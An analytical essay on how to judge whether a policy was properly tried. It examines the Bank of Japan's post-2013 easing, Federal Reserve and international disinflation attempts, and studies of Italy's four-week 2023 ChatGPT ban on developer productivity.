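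Another reader pasted Sumner's comments into the discussion. Sumner was sure that the new policy had raised real GDP, but he thought "trillions of dollars" was excessive, since the amount of money does not affect how much a country produces in the long run. He also thought Barnett had looked at too little evidence. He noted that share prices had risen as if investors expected growth, unemployment had fallen well below its 2006 level, and the economy had coped better with the 2014 tax rise than with the one in the 1990s. Japan's working-age population was also falling steeply, which should have slowed growth, so the policy could have helped even if the growth trend did not change. Sumner concluded that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong.

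Yudkowsky's reading is the hardest of the four to defend. It relies on a falling trend that does not appear in the official data and on a single year's growth, some of which may have come from purchases ahead of the tax rise. The commenter's position is more careful, but it is not the book's. Yudkowsky called the programme his "preferred alternative" and counted it as a test. Others proposed "not applicable" only after the evidence for "true" had turned out to be weak.

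### The verdict depends on the outcome

The four positions rest partly on different measures of success. Nominal output is the value of everything the country produces at current prices, so it rises when either production or prices rise. Real output removes the effect of price changes.

| Outcome | Record | What it suggests about the easing |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal output | Grew about 2% a year from 2013 to 2017 | A clear improvement |
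| Real output | Grew about 1% a year from 2013 to 2017, with no visible change in trend | Little or no effect |
| Employment | Unemployment fell well below its 2006 level, but with no obvious break in 2013 | Perhaps some effect |
| Inflation | Prices stopped falling, but inflation stayed below 2% until 2022 | Some effect, but the Bank missed its target |

The improvement in nominal output is larger than it looks. Ueda (2024), in *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, says that nominal output rose by only 4% between 2000 and 2019. Four years of 2% growth add up to about 8%, so nominal output must have shrunk by nearly 4% over the rest of those two decades. Some of the 8% came from the consumption tax rise, because nominal GDP includes that tax.

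Another commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that Sumner thinks central banks should target nominal output. By that standard the programme was a partial success, and Yudkowsky had judged it on a measure that need not move by any particular amount under Sumner's approach. How much a rise in nominal output raises real output depends on how quickly wages and prices adjust. If prices rise by 2% and wages don't change, hiring becomes more profitable and firms produce more, but if wages also rise by 2%, firms have no new reason to hire.

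The employment gains are ambiguous evidence for another reason. Ueda says that as demand for labour rose, more women and older people took jobs, which held wages down. Their hiring counts as a success if the easing was meant to create work, but the new workers also help to explain why inflation fell short.

The Bank of Japan set its measure of success in advance when it promised 2% inflation in about two years. By that measure, the programme failed. Yudkowsky's book appeared four years after the programme began, when a writer could already see the results and choose which ones to judge the programme by.

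### What the easing seems to have achieved

An effect of about 1% is hard to find in a graph of GDP because growth changes for many other reasons. Economists have tried to isolate the Bank's contribution, which requires accounting for central banks' tendency to ease when the economy is weak.

*Macroeconomic Effects of Unconventional Monetary Policy in Japan* (Fujita, Iiboshi and Shintani, 2025) uses a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the recent values of all the variables. The six variables are real GDP, inflation (excluding the effect of the consumption tax), the ten-year bond yield, the exchange rate, share prices and growth in bank lending. The data are monthly, from January 2007 to December 2024.

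Such a model makes errors, and each error mixes several kinds of surprise. An unexpected fall in bond yields might come from the Bank's easing or from bad economic news. To separate them, Fujita and colleagues relied on three announcements that had startled investors: the original programme in April 2013, its expansion in October 2014 and the negative interest rate in January 2016. On the day of the first, the yen fell from 93.4 to 95.6 per dollar and the ten-year yield dropped from 0.55% to 0.455%. They generated many versions of the model and kept only those that met two conditions:

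- The Bank's policy came as an unexpected easing on all three occasions.
- After the 2016 announcement, this surprise explained more of the unexpected change in bond yields than all the other surprises put together.

In the versions that remained, an easing that lowers the ten-year yield by 0.1 percentage points raises real GDP by 0.4% after three years and inflation by about 0.1 points for roughly a year. Fujita and colleagues then removed the Bank's surprises from the history of 2013 to 2024 and estimated that the surprises had raised the level of real GDP by 1.0% on average, and annual inflation by 0.2 points. When they measured policy with an estimated short-term rate that can go below zero, the figures were 1.4% and 0.3 points.

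These results depend heavily on the method's assumptions. With an older technique that assumes a fixed order in which variables respond, inflation and share prices at first fell after an easing. Fujita and colleagues see this as a flaw in the older technique, which is reasonable. Their uncertainty ranges cover 68% of the probability, a less strict standard than the usual 95%. The estimates also measure only the effects of unexpected policy changes. Shinzo Abe had campaigned on monetary policy before becoming prime minister, and the Bank noted in April 2013 that expectations of new policies had already improved financial markets. The model may miss some of that announcement effect.

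Bank economists Haba, Izawa and colleagues (2025) asked the broader question of how the economy would have developed with none of these measures. In *Measuring Policy Effects since the Introduction of Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing*, they constructed paths for interest rates and expected inflation without the programme and fed them into the Bank's model of the economy. They found that up to mid-2023 the policy had raised real GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% on average, and inflation by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The reliability of these estimates depends on the assumed path for expected inflation, which nobody observed.

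*Macroeconomic Effects and Spillovers from Bank of Japan Unconventional Monetary Policy*, an International Monetary Fund study by Carrière-Swallow, Kindberg-Hanlon and Smirnov (2025), also found that easing raised economic activity and lowered unemployment. It estimated these effects from sudden price movements around the Bank's announcements. But a study by Nakashima and others, summarised by Fujita and colleagues, separated the effects of increasing the quantity of money and of changing the kinds of assets the Bank bought, and found that only the change in assets stimulated the economy. If that is right, the doubling of the monetary base, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind, was the less useful half of the programme.

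The Bank's own review of December 2024 found that the easing had lowered long-term interest rates by about 1 percentage point, according to investingLive (2024). The other half of the plan was to raise inflation expectations. Kihara reported for Reuters that the Bank concluded the easing had raised them somewhat, but too little to reach 2%, because firms and households were so used to flat prices and wages.

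The economist Hiroshi Yoshikawa, commenting on the review, told Reuters that the Bank was blaming the public's mindset when it should have questioned its theory, which he called "fundamentally wrong". Kiuchi, who dissented in 2013, also wanted a deeper explanation of the shortfall. He adds that the Bank had hardly tried to measure side effects such as distorted financial markets and weaker fiscal discipline, some of which take many years to appear (Kiuchi, 2025). Ueda, Kuroda's successor, judges that the overall effect has been positive so far but accepts that the costs could still grow.

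### What a partial dose should have done

Barnett disputed the claim that Japan never tested the theory, writing that "they didn't go far enough" is different from "they never tested my theory". He argued that if the old policy was causing a loss of several trillion dollars, even an inadequate change should have produced some large, noticeable effects.

The strength of this argument depends on whether "trillions" means a total or an annual loss, which the book does not specify. Japan's GDP was about $5 trillion in 2013, so a loss of $2 trillion spread over fifteen years would be about 2.7% of GDP a year, while a loss of $2 trillion every year would be about 40%.

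Some rough arithmetic shows what a partial dose would do in each case. When the programme began, inflation was slightly negative, so the target required a rise of about 2 points. If the Bank's economists are right that the policy added about 0.6 points, Japan received roughly 30% of the dose. Suppose that 30% of the dose recovers 30% of the loss, and that the gain builds up evenly over four years. Suppose also that growth varies from year to year by 1.5 points (one standard deviation) for unrelated reasons, so that a four-year average varies by 0.75. If average growth then turns out exactly as it would have been without the policy, the likelihood ratio is

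LR = e^(−x² / (2 × 0.75²))

where x is the extra growth, in points a year, that the partial dose should have produced. The ratio compares a loss of the assumed size with no loss at all.

| Assumed loss | Share of annual GDP | GDP gain from 30% of the dose | Extra growth a year | Likelihood ratio if growth did not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion over 15 years | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.2 points | 0.97 |
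| $5 trillion over 15 years | 6.7% | 2% | 0.5 points | 0.80 |
| $2 trillion every year | 40% | 12% | 3 points | Below 0.001 |

Barnett's argument therefore rules out a loss of trillions a year but is barely evidence against a loss of $2 trillion over fifteen years. Yudkowsky wrote that the economy had been running about 2.3% below capacity, which is close to the smaller loss. But growth in 2013 could not have confirmed a loss that small either. Even if growth had risen by exactly the predicted 0.2 points, the ratio would have been only 1.04.

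How much the policy raised inflation also matters. Fujita and colleagues estimate that it added 0.2 points, about 10% of what the target required. Even if the loss were $2 trillion a year, the policy would then have added only about 1 point to annual growth, and the ratio for unchanged growth would be 0.41.

All this assumes that the effects of easing are proportional to its size. That is fairly plausible for the part of the programme that worked through interest rates, because a firm that would borrow at 1% but not at 2% does not need to believe anything about the Bank's long-term plans. Early easing may even raise output more than later easing, because as unemployed workers find jobs and idle factories start up, more of the effect goes into prices. In that case, 30% of the easing should recover more than 30% of the loss, which strengthens Barnett's argument.

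Partial success is least likely to bring a proportional share of the benefit when a policy works by changing expectations. A shop that raises its prices when its rivals do not will lose customers. If everyone expects prices to rise by 2% a year, the shop can raise its own safely, and its workers will ask for matching wages. A policy that lifts inflation from zero to 0.6% may leave every shop as cautious as before. In a speech in March 2017, a Bank of Japan policymaker argued along these lines that people would have to live with inflation of 2% or more for some time before they came to expect it. If so, most of the benefit comes only past a threshold that the Bank did not reach, and the weak results are little evidence of what would have happened if it had.

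Credibility can create a similar threshold. A promise that investors doubt has less effect, and weak results make the central bank more likely to give up. The Bank had raised rates early twice before, and it then missed its two-year deadline. Sumner had complained of weak credibility well before the argument with Barnett. He wrote on Econlib (2016) that markets had not believed the Bank's latest move and that interest rates were about the worst thing it could have chosen to peg.

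Events after 2022 give the threshold idea some support. Import prices pushed inflation well above 2%, and firms that had held their prices for years began to change them. In a survey that Ueda describes, more than 80% of firms said it had become easier to pass on costs, and about 90% had become more willing to raise wages. A large shock seems to have changed firms' behavior after years of gentle pressure had failed to, though a growing shortage of workers was pushing them in the same direction.

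This still did not test Yudkowsky's claim, because the inflation he wanted would have come from people spending more. Imported inflation makes a country poorer because it has to pay more for the same oil and food. Himino notes that total real wages fell in 2022 and 2023, and attributes the fall mainly to the cost of imports.

Much of the disagreement over "never tested" comes from treating the theory's two claims as one. The first is that creating a great deal of money will raise inflation. The Bank created as much money as it had planned, and then more, but inflation rose much less than it had predicted. That is theory failure, at least for this amount of money and this way of issuing it. The second claim is that higher inflation, or faster growth in spending, would have raised real output substantially. The programme tested this only weakly because inflation hardly rose, so the commenter's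 "antecedent not met" is right about the second claim but not the first.

### When "it was never properly tried" is a fair defence

The defence is easy to abuse. One reader of Barnett's post argued that the Bank had not gone far enough, since income per head grew by only about 1% a year from 2013 to 2021 when the prescription was "something like 4%". This reader was judging the strength of the policy by its result. By that rule, slow growth always shows that the policy was too weak, and no outcome could count against the theory.

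A fair version of this argument has to state beforehand how much is required, in terms others can check. The Bank of Japan did this when it named 2% inflation and a date. Yudkowsky writes in his book that Japan needed more money but doesn't say how much, and he accepts the 2013 programme as sufficient. Sumner's 2016 complaint is better evidence of a consistent view because he made it while the programme was still running, but that was three years after it started, and he doesn't say how much easing would have been enough.

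The defender also needs to show that the dose fell short using an intermediate outcome, not the final result in dispute. The Bank of Japan had said that its programme would work by lowering long-term interest rates and raising expected inflation. Interest rates fell by about a point, but expected inflation rose too little. Someone who believes that 2% inflation would have raised output can cite that shortfall in expectations without mentioning output. The same evidence can't defend the theory that creating money reliably produces inflation, because the missing inflation is that theory's failure.

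Lastly, the defender should say what effect the partial dose should have had. If effects are proportional, a third of the dose should give about a third of the benefit, which one can look for. The estimated gain of 1.0% to 1.8% of GDP is consistent with a loss of a few percent a year but far too small for a loss of 40%. If the defender believes there is a threshold, they should say where it is and why, as the Bank's policymaker did in 2017. Otherwise they can raise the threshold every time a larger programme disappoints.

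If easing works only above some threshold, it is also harder to argue for trying it again. The Bank bought assets on an enormous scale for more than a decade and still did not get inflation to 2% by its own efforts. A bolder version might have succeeded, but its supporters would have to explain how a central bank could carry it out.

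## Fights against inflation that were given up early

Japan's central bank spent two decades trying to raise inflation, but most central banks have had to lower it. They have tried often enough for economists to compare many attempts, including some that policymakers abandoned while inflation was still high. With more cases, economists can check whether stopping early and failing tend to go together, though it is harder to tell whether one causes the other.

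### Why the pain comes first

To lower inflation, a central bank raises interest rates or slows the growth of the money supply. Spending and output fall first. Firms with unsold goods then raise prices by less, and workers who fear for their jobs accept smaller pay rises. This takes time because many firms set prices and wages months ahead. Jobs are therefore lost well before inflation falls, and anyone who judges the policy in between sees the harm and almost none of the benefit.

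Milton Friedman, the best-known advocate of the view that inflation comes from excessive money growth, called these lags "long and variable", but he misjudged them himself. *Milton Friedman and U.S. Monetary History* (Nelson, 2007) recounts that he predicted in August 1969 that US inflation would start to fall by the end of the year, then admitted in June 1970 that the effect was coming later than he had hoped. In 1971 he went back to the post-war data and found that inflation followed money growth after 11 to 31 months.

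In *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy*, Havránek and Rusnák (2012) pooled 198 estimates from 67 studies of how many months a one-point rise in interest rates takes to have its largest downward effect on prices, compared with the level they would otherwise have reached. After adjusting for weaknesses in the studies' methods, they put the average lag at 29 months, with a standard deviation of 19. The unadjusted average for the United States is 42 months.

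The long averages partly reflect how Havránek and Rusnák measured the lag. In 98 of the 198 estimates, the gap was still widening when the study's time frame ended, often after five years, and they counted that last month as the lag. Those estimates average 49 months, and the rest average 18. Inflation is below its normal path only while the gap is growing, so the widest gap marks the end of the effect on inflation. Some of the fall in inflation should therefore be visible well before month 29.

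Havránek and Rusnák found that the largest fall in prices after a one-point rise in interest rates averages 0.9%. In *The overstated effects of conventional monetary policy on output and prices*, Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues (2025) found strong signs of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones, across 409 studies. After correcting for it, they think a fall of more than 0.25% is unlikely. A fall of that size over two years would lower annual inflation by about an eighth of a point, too little to notice in the monthly figures. These estimates are for a single unexpected rise, though, and a sustained campaign can lower prices much more.

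### Nine attempts by the Federal Reserve

For *Lessons from History for Successful Disinflation*, Romer and Romer (2024) read the minutes and transcripts of the committee that sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. They looked for times when the committee's members said that current inflation was too high, acted to reduce it and accepted that this might reduce output. They searched for attempts because a list of times when inflation fell would leave out the failures. They found nine attempts that took place between 1946 and 2016.

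They then graded, on a scale of 1 to 5, how committed the Fed was at the start of each attempt. An attempt scored higher if members would accept deep output losses, believed that monetary policy could do the job alone, had a clear goal, or were trying again after backing off too soon. The 1978 attempt scored lowest. Chairman G. William Miller wanted to avoid a recession, and when he listed six policies needed against inflation, he put monetary policy sixth. The 1958 and 1981 attempts scored highest. In 1981, one member told the committee that "we've backed off and we've made a mistake each time".

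| Attempt began | Commitment | Months until the Fed stopped | Had it reached its goal? | What inflation did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1947 | 3 | 17 | Yes | Fell from about 8% to below zero in 1949 |
| August 1955 | 3 | 8 | No | Rose at first, then was about 2 points lower after three years |
| September 1958 | 5 | 18 | Yes | Stayed very low through 1965 |
| December 1968 | 2 | 13 | No | Stayed above 4% for almost three years |
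| April 1974 | 2 | 6 | No | Little lasting change once oil prices had settled |
| August 1978 | 1 | 7 | No | No sign of a fall |
| October 1979 | 4 | 7 | No | Roughly flat for a year |
| May 1981 | 5 | 14 | Largely | Fell quickly, to below 3% by the end of 1984 |
| December 1988 | 3 | 7 | Largely | Fell by about 2 points over four years |

The Fed stopped early in five of the nine attempts. Romer and Romer call three of those five, in 1968, 1974 and 1978, abject failures. Inflation came down after the 1955 attempt, perhaps helped by a recession in 1957–58, and the Fed resumed the 1979 attempt a year after dropping it. Fed policymakers most often stopped because the damage to output was more than they would tolerate. Some also felt that monetary policy had done its part, or feared that Congress would respond to a recession with spending that revived inflation.

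All the clear failures followed an early stop, but this is partly true by definition. Romer and Romer call a stop premature if the Fed had not reached its goal. If inflation had fallen in 1974 for unrelated reasons, the same decision to ease would not have counted as premature. The 1988 attempt was a borderline case. The Fed stopped after seven months, as it had in 1978, and inflation didn't begin to fall steadily until almost two years after the attempt began. Romer and Romer count the goal as largely reached because Chairman Alan Greenspan believed that inflationary pressure was fading, and he turned out to be right.

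The longest attempt lasted 18 months, which was shorter than the average lag Havránek and Rusnák found. The Fed had to decide whether to continue before it could see the full effect of its actions.

The regression estimates that inflation falls by about half a point after five years with the lowest commitment, and by 3 points with the highest. The method builds in that gap because it estimates one effect and multiplies it by the commitment score, so a score of 5 must always have five times the effect of a score of 1. The evidence that commitment matters is instead that a model with the scores fits the history better than one that treats all nine attempts alike.

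### The United States from 1979 to 1982

Paul Volcker chaired the Fed during both the 1979 and 1981 attempts to lower inflation. Until October 1979, the Fed had kept the overnight interest rate within a band usually half to three-quarters of a percentage point wide. Volcker persuaded the Fed's policy committee to aim for slower money growth instead and let the rate move between 11.5% and 15.5%. According to *Managing a New Policy Framework* (Kliesen and Wheelock, 2020), he wanted a step dramatic enough to convince financial markets that the Fed was serious about inflation after it had risen for a decade.

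Consumer price inflation still reached about 15% in 1980. In March of that year, President Carter and the Fed added direct controls on credit, and output collapsed in the following quarter. In May, one Fed governor compared the situation to a classic depression, and the Fed's policy committee eased policy, even though several members said they still worried about inflation. Interest rates then fell sharply over the summer.

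By December members were describing this as an error they must not repeat. They tightened again, and Romer and Romer date the new attempt to May 1981. This time the Fed kept policy tight until July 1982, through a second and deeper recession. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, fell from 9.7% in early 1980 to below 3% by the end of 1984. Unemployment, about 6% when the campaign began, peaked at 10.8% in late 1982.

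Someone judging in July 1980 would have seen high inflation, a recession and a central bank that had already backed down. Friedman called the Fed's record a "disgraceful performance" that month, though only nine months had passed since October 1979, less than the shortest lag he had found in 1971. In July 1983, inflation was around 4% and unemployment was above 9%, so an observer might have concluded that tight money works but does terrible harm.

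These two observers are partly judging different things. The first is right that a seven-month attempt had not brought inflation down, and wrong only to conclude that tight money cannot do so. But the fall in inflation by 1983 does not show that the first attempt succeeded. On Friedman's range of lags, tightening between October 1979 and May 1980 could have been lowering inflation at any time from September 1980 to December 1982. Core inflation did dip just before the Fed tightened again, but for much of that period the second attempt was also pushing inflation down, and nobody can tell how much of the fall each attempt caused. The credit controls make the first attempt even harder to judge, because they deepened the slump that made the Fed retreat.

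The matter was still unsettled in 1983. In July of that year, Friedman wrote that the country would be fortunate to escape both double-digit inflation and a new recession in 1984, and it escaped both.

If the Fed's members were right to regret easing in 1980, stopping early led to more job losses. People lost work that year, but the Fed eased before inflation had fallen, and a second recession followed. Keeping policy tight in May 1980 might have meant one long recession instead of two, and no one knows whether it would have been milder overall.

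### Was it a test of monetarism?

Many people saw the change of October 1979 as a victory for monetarism, the school of thought that Milton Friedman led. Its main advice was that a central bank should make the money supply grow at a low, steady rate and not try to smooth out booms and slumps. In May 1984 the *American Economic Review* printed two papers titled *Lessons from the 1979-1982 Monetary Policy Experiment*, which reached opposite conclusions. Benjamin Friedman (1984) examined six propositions in favour of money targets, including the link between money and inflation, and found that the episode gave "doubt rather than confidence" in every one. Milton Friedman argued that the Fed had adopted the language of monetarism without the policy, so the episode did not test monetarism.

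He was right about what the Fed did. Scott Sumner points out in *Was the so-called “monetarist experiment” ever tried?* (TheMoneyIllusion) that money growth became much less stable in those years, which moved policy further from Friedman's rule.

Friedman's defence also meets the conditions that Yudkowsky's supporters struggled to meet in the case of Japan. He had asked for steady money growth long before 1979. When the Fed announced its new procedures, he said he would "remain skeptical until I see proof", and he complained about erratic money growth in July 1980, before anyone knew the outcome. He was pointing to a shortfall in how the Fed applied the policy, not to disappointing results. He also named a cause that the Fed could have fixed. The Fed based banks' required reserves on their past deposits, which made the money supply hard to control in the short run.

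But the episode did test some of monetarism's claims. Fed officials in the 1970s had widely blamed inflation on budget deficits, wage demands and other forces outside their control. Monetarists said the central bank could bring inflation down, and it did. The episode did not test whether steady money growth would have done so with fewer job losses, because nobody tried it.

Friedman's forecasts count against a third claim, that money growth predicts inflation well enough to guide policy. From early 1982 he relied almost entirely on M1, a narrow measure of money consisting mostly of cash and checking accounts. When M1 grew at double-digit rates in 1982–83, he predicted inflation of 8% for 1983 and 8% to 10% for 1985. Actual inflation was about 4% in 1983 and stayed below 5% in every month through the end of 1986. A rule of steady M1 growth needs a stable link between M1 and inflation, so his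 forecast errors are evidence against the rule even though the Fed never followed it.

Nelson notes that Friedman would probably have avoided his worst errors by staying with M2, a broader measure he had preferred in 1981. This is only a partial defense of the theory, because a central bank has to choose its measure in advance, and Friedman, the leading monetarist of the day, chose the wrong one.

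### A hundred inflation shocks

The International Monetary Fund working paper *One Hundred Inflation Shocks* (Ari, Mulas-Granados and colleagues, 2023) looked across many countries for years in which inflation jumped by at least 2 percentage points after a fairly stable period. It counted a shock as "resolved" if inflation returned to within 1 point of its old rate within five years. The version published in 2026 covers 56 countries from 1973 to 2014.

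| | All shocks | Shocks from the 1973 and 1979 oil crises |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 111 | 61 |
| Resolved within five years | 64 (58%) | 29 (48%) |
| Unresolved | 47 | 32 |
| Unresolved after a "premature celebration" | 42 | 28 |

Even the resolved shocks took more than three years to resolve on average. "Premature celebration" is defined only by the path of inflation, although the term suggests that governments relaxed too soon. It covers any unresolved shock in which inflation fell by at least 1 point, or by more than a tenth of the initial jump, within three years. Ari and colleagues offer early easing as one explanation. Another is that a jump in oil prices dropped out of the annual comparison while the rest of inflation continued. Inflation also fell at first in the resolved cases, so the figure of 42 out of 47 is not enough by itself to show that easing did the harm.

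Ari and colleagues' evidence on policy comes from the oil-crisis shocks. Countries that resolved them raised the real short-term interest rate by about 1 point on average, while in the others it fell by 4.5 points. This gap exaggerates the difference in policy, because the real rate is calculated by subtracting the same year's inflation from the interest rate. If two countries both hold their rate at 10%, and inflation falls to 5% in one but stays at 12% in the other, their real rates are 5% and −2%. The successful country then appears to have had much tighter policy.

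Money growth is less open to this problem. It slowed by 4 points in the countries that succeeded and sped up by 3 in those that did not, though the data are so sparse that this difference could be due to chance. Money growth also varied more from year to year in the countries that failed. That difference is statistically significant, and it is the result that bears most directly on early stopping.

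Canada gave up its fight against inflation early. Inflation there rose from 3% to 12% between 1972 and 1974, and policymakers tightened policy after some initial loosening. Once inflation had fallen to 8%, they loosened policy again and kept it loose ahead of the 1979 election, and inflation picked up. Britain, by contrast, persisted after 1979. Its real interest rate rose from −5% to 7% between 1980 and 1984, and inflation fell, while unemployment rose from 5% to 12%.

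### Is stopping early a cause or a symptom?

A government with little appetite for the fight may stop early and also fail for other reasons. It may tighten too gently from the start, or let its budget deficit grow. Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Take 100 strongly committed governments, of which 70% succeed, and 100 weakly committed ones, of which 20% succeed, and suppose that stopping early makes no difference to either group. If 20 of the strong governments and 80 of the weak ones stop early, the results are:

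| | Stopped early | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Strong governments that succeed | 14 of 20 | 56 of 80 |
| Weak governments that succeed | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| All that succeed | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Governments that carry on succeed twice as often, although carrying on achieves nothing.

Romer and Romer accept that commitment comes first, and argue that it works mainly by making policymakers persist. In the records, the beliefs that mark an attempt as weak at the outset, such as a refusal to risk a recession, reappear as the reasons for ending it. They also tested whether a committed central bank lowers inflation by changing what people expect. Across the nine attempts, professional forecasts of inflation fell noticeably around news of the Fed's commitment only in 1981, when inflation was already falling. They concede that the test is weak, since most of the forecasts looked only about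 a year ahead. Their analysis also doesn't separate stopping early from tightening less in the first place.

Nine attempts are too few to settle much. All three of the weakest were among the five that stopped early, but this would happen about 12% of the time even if early stops fell at random (5/9 × 4/8 × 3/7). Those three are also closer to one case than to three. They came within ten years of each other, when Fed officials were too optimistic about how fast the economy could grow and doubted that a slump would lower inflation, and when two oil shocks pushed prices up whatever the Fed did.

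A better check is to compare attempts with similar commitment. The 1955 and 1988 attempts both scored 3 for commitment. The Fed stopped the 1955 attempt early and largely finished the 1988 one, yet inflation fell by about 2 points after each. The two Volcker attempts, which scored 4 and 5, suggest that stopping early does matter, since inflation hardly moved in the year after October 1979 and fell fast after May 1981. But oil prices were rising during much of the 1979 attempt, and the 1981 attempt probably benefited from delayed effects of the earlier one.

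Ari and colleagues have more cases and can rule out more alternative explanations. Because the unresolved shocks were larger, averaging 9.6 points against 4.0 for the resolved ones, they repeated the analysis without the largest shocks and got nearly the same results. They also measured how each country's policy changed after the shock, which removes the effect of national traits that stay constant. Neither step accounts for differences in resolve that appear only once a shock arrives. The central bank's legal independence might serve as a measure of resolve, and it didn't differ significantly between the two groups in the oil-crisis shocks. But it is a poor measure, because the Fed was as legally independent under Miller as under Volcker. Ari and colleagues present all their results as associations, not causal effects.

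Separating the two explanations would require cases where a committed central bank had to stop for reasons unrelated to its resolve or the state of the economy, and neither study isolates any. If stopping early causes the failure, a hesitant government can improve its chances just by continuing for another year, but another year of the same policy may mostly add to job losses if hesitation also led the government to tighten too little.

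## Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023

The Italian regulator that banned ChatGPT wanted to protect personal data and keep young children away from the chatbot. Most of the researchers who studied the ban instead measured how much code Italians wrote or how Italian shares performed. By contrast, economists who judge a fight against inflation look at inflation itself, which is what the central bank was trying to change.

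### What the authority ordered and what OpenAI changed

On 20 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's public release, its developer, OpenAI, discovered a fault that had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order temporarily forbidding OpenAI to process the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded the next day by blocking visitors with Italian internet addresses.

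The authority was enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Its central complaint was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It also said OpenAI told people too little about how it used their data and had no system to check users' ages. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, listed both of these complaints when it later ruled on the case.

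On 11 April, after OpenAI had offered to cooperate, the authority agreed to suspend the order and set out measures for OpenAI to take, including an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had added age checks meant to keep out children under 13 and had given users a way to object to the use of their data in training (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, 2023).

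The authority called the ban temporary from the start and lifted it after OpenAI made concessions, so its short duration does not by itself show that it failed. But the authority could instead have lifted the ban because it gave in to pressure, and it was under some. Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini said publicly that he hoped Italians could use ChatGPT again as soon as possible. Deciding between these explanations requires looking at what OpenAI conceded.

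### The first estimate: output down by half

The ban came without warning, in one country, for reasons unrelated to the economy, so economists could use it to estimate what ChatGPT was worth. The first estimate appeared while the ban was still in force. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied just over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It used difference-in-differences to compare 1,786 users in Italy with users in Austria and France, and reported that the Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

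The 50% refers to software releases, which are finished versions of a program that a developer publishes for download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, about 2.4% published a release on an average day. In Italy that share fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the other countries.

The number of cases is small. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation. At a daily rate of 0.024, one would expect roughly 46 cases over two days of a developer publishing a release on a given day (960 × 2 × 0.024). A fall of 0.012 in that rate would mean 23 fewer. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% range from a fall of about 9% to one of about 91%.

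Kreitmeir and Raschky had three other measures of activity, and none of them changed significantly. Total activity on GitHub rose slightly. Among users who listed no organisation, none of the four measures changed significantly. Only one of the eight tests, the one on releases, therefore gave a clear result. If the ban had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold. The tests overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. Releases were Kreitmeir and Raschky's preferred measure, which is reassuring if they chose it before they saw the results.

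The researchers attributed the quick recovery to developers evading the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country, and Italian searches for VPNs jumped on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, then faded over the next three days. On this account, developers lost two days finding a way around the block and then went back to work. But if they had only postponed their releases, they would probably have released more than normal afterward to catch up, and over the next three working days releases were no higher than normal.

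### A second paper with a different answer

A year later, the same two economists replaced their paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison countries. They also changed the main outcome from releases to whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, which about 23% of users did. The estimated effect of the ban on that share was a small increase that was not significant.

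The results differed by the users' experience. Developers who had opened their accounts before 2017 showed no systematic change in overall output, though they closed somewhat fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that programmers work through. Developers with newer accounts became more active. They were about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

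Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been hindering beginners. They cite a study in which it got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also accept that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

The paper's correction for the number of outcomes tested weakens the evidence that beginners gained. The rise in their activity is no longer significant at the 5% level, although the rise in their accepted changes still is.

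Easter also complicates the result. It fell on 9 April in 2023, so the whole "after" period, Monday to Thursday, was the run-up to a holiday weekend. Kreitmeir and Raschky checked for a holiday effect by repeating the analysis for the week before Easter 2022, when there was no ban. They found no significant effect and took this as reassurance. But the estimated rise for less experienced users was 1.6 percentage points in 2022, compared with 1.9 in 2023. The 2022 sample was smaller and its estimate imprecise, so the check cannot rule out that less experienced Italian developers are slightly busier than those in neighbouring countries before every Easter.

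### Sixteen weeks and a second test

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. They counted each user's weekly actions and grouped them into three outcomes. The table shows how much each outcome changed in Italy from its level before the ban, relative to the change in the other two countries.

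| Outcome | During the ban | After access returned |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity (new projects and code contributions) | −6.4% | −0.7%, not significant |
| Knowledge sharing (reviewing code, reporting problems, discussion) | −2.8%, not significant | +9.6% |
| Skill acquisition (using a new programming language) | −8.4%, significant only at the 10% level | +1.3%, not significant |

An average Italian user made about six code contributions a week, so a fall of 6.4% is about one and a half fewer contributions per user over the four-week ban.

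Bonabi and colleagues kept measuring after the ban ended on 28 April, so they could also test whether productivity recovered. A study that stops during the ban cannot separate the ban's effect from that of anything else that began to hold back Italian developers at about the same time, such as a slump in the country's software industry. A slump would probably have lasted into May. But productivity fell when access disappeared and returned to its old level when access was restored, so any other cause would have to have started and stopped on roughly the same dates. The 6.4% figure is therefore better supported than either of the earlier results.

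Holidays are one rival explanation. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of working days in each country and week, but this misses people who take extra days off around a public holiday. They estimate that productivity was 7.9% lower in the first week of the ban, almost normal in the third and 7.4% lower in the fourth. The fourth week included Italy's Liberation Day, which fell on a Tuesday, and some Italians will have taken the Monday off as well. France, home to four-fifths of the comparison users, has no holiday on that date.

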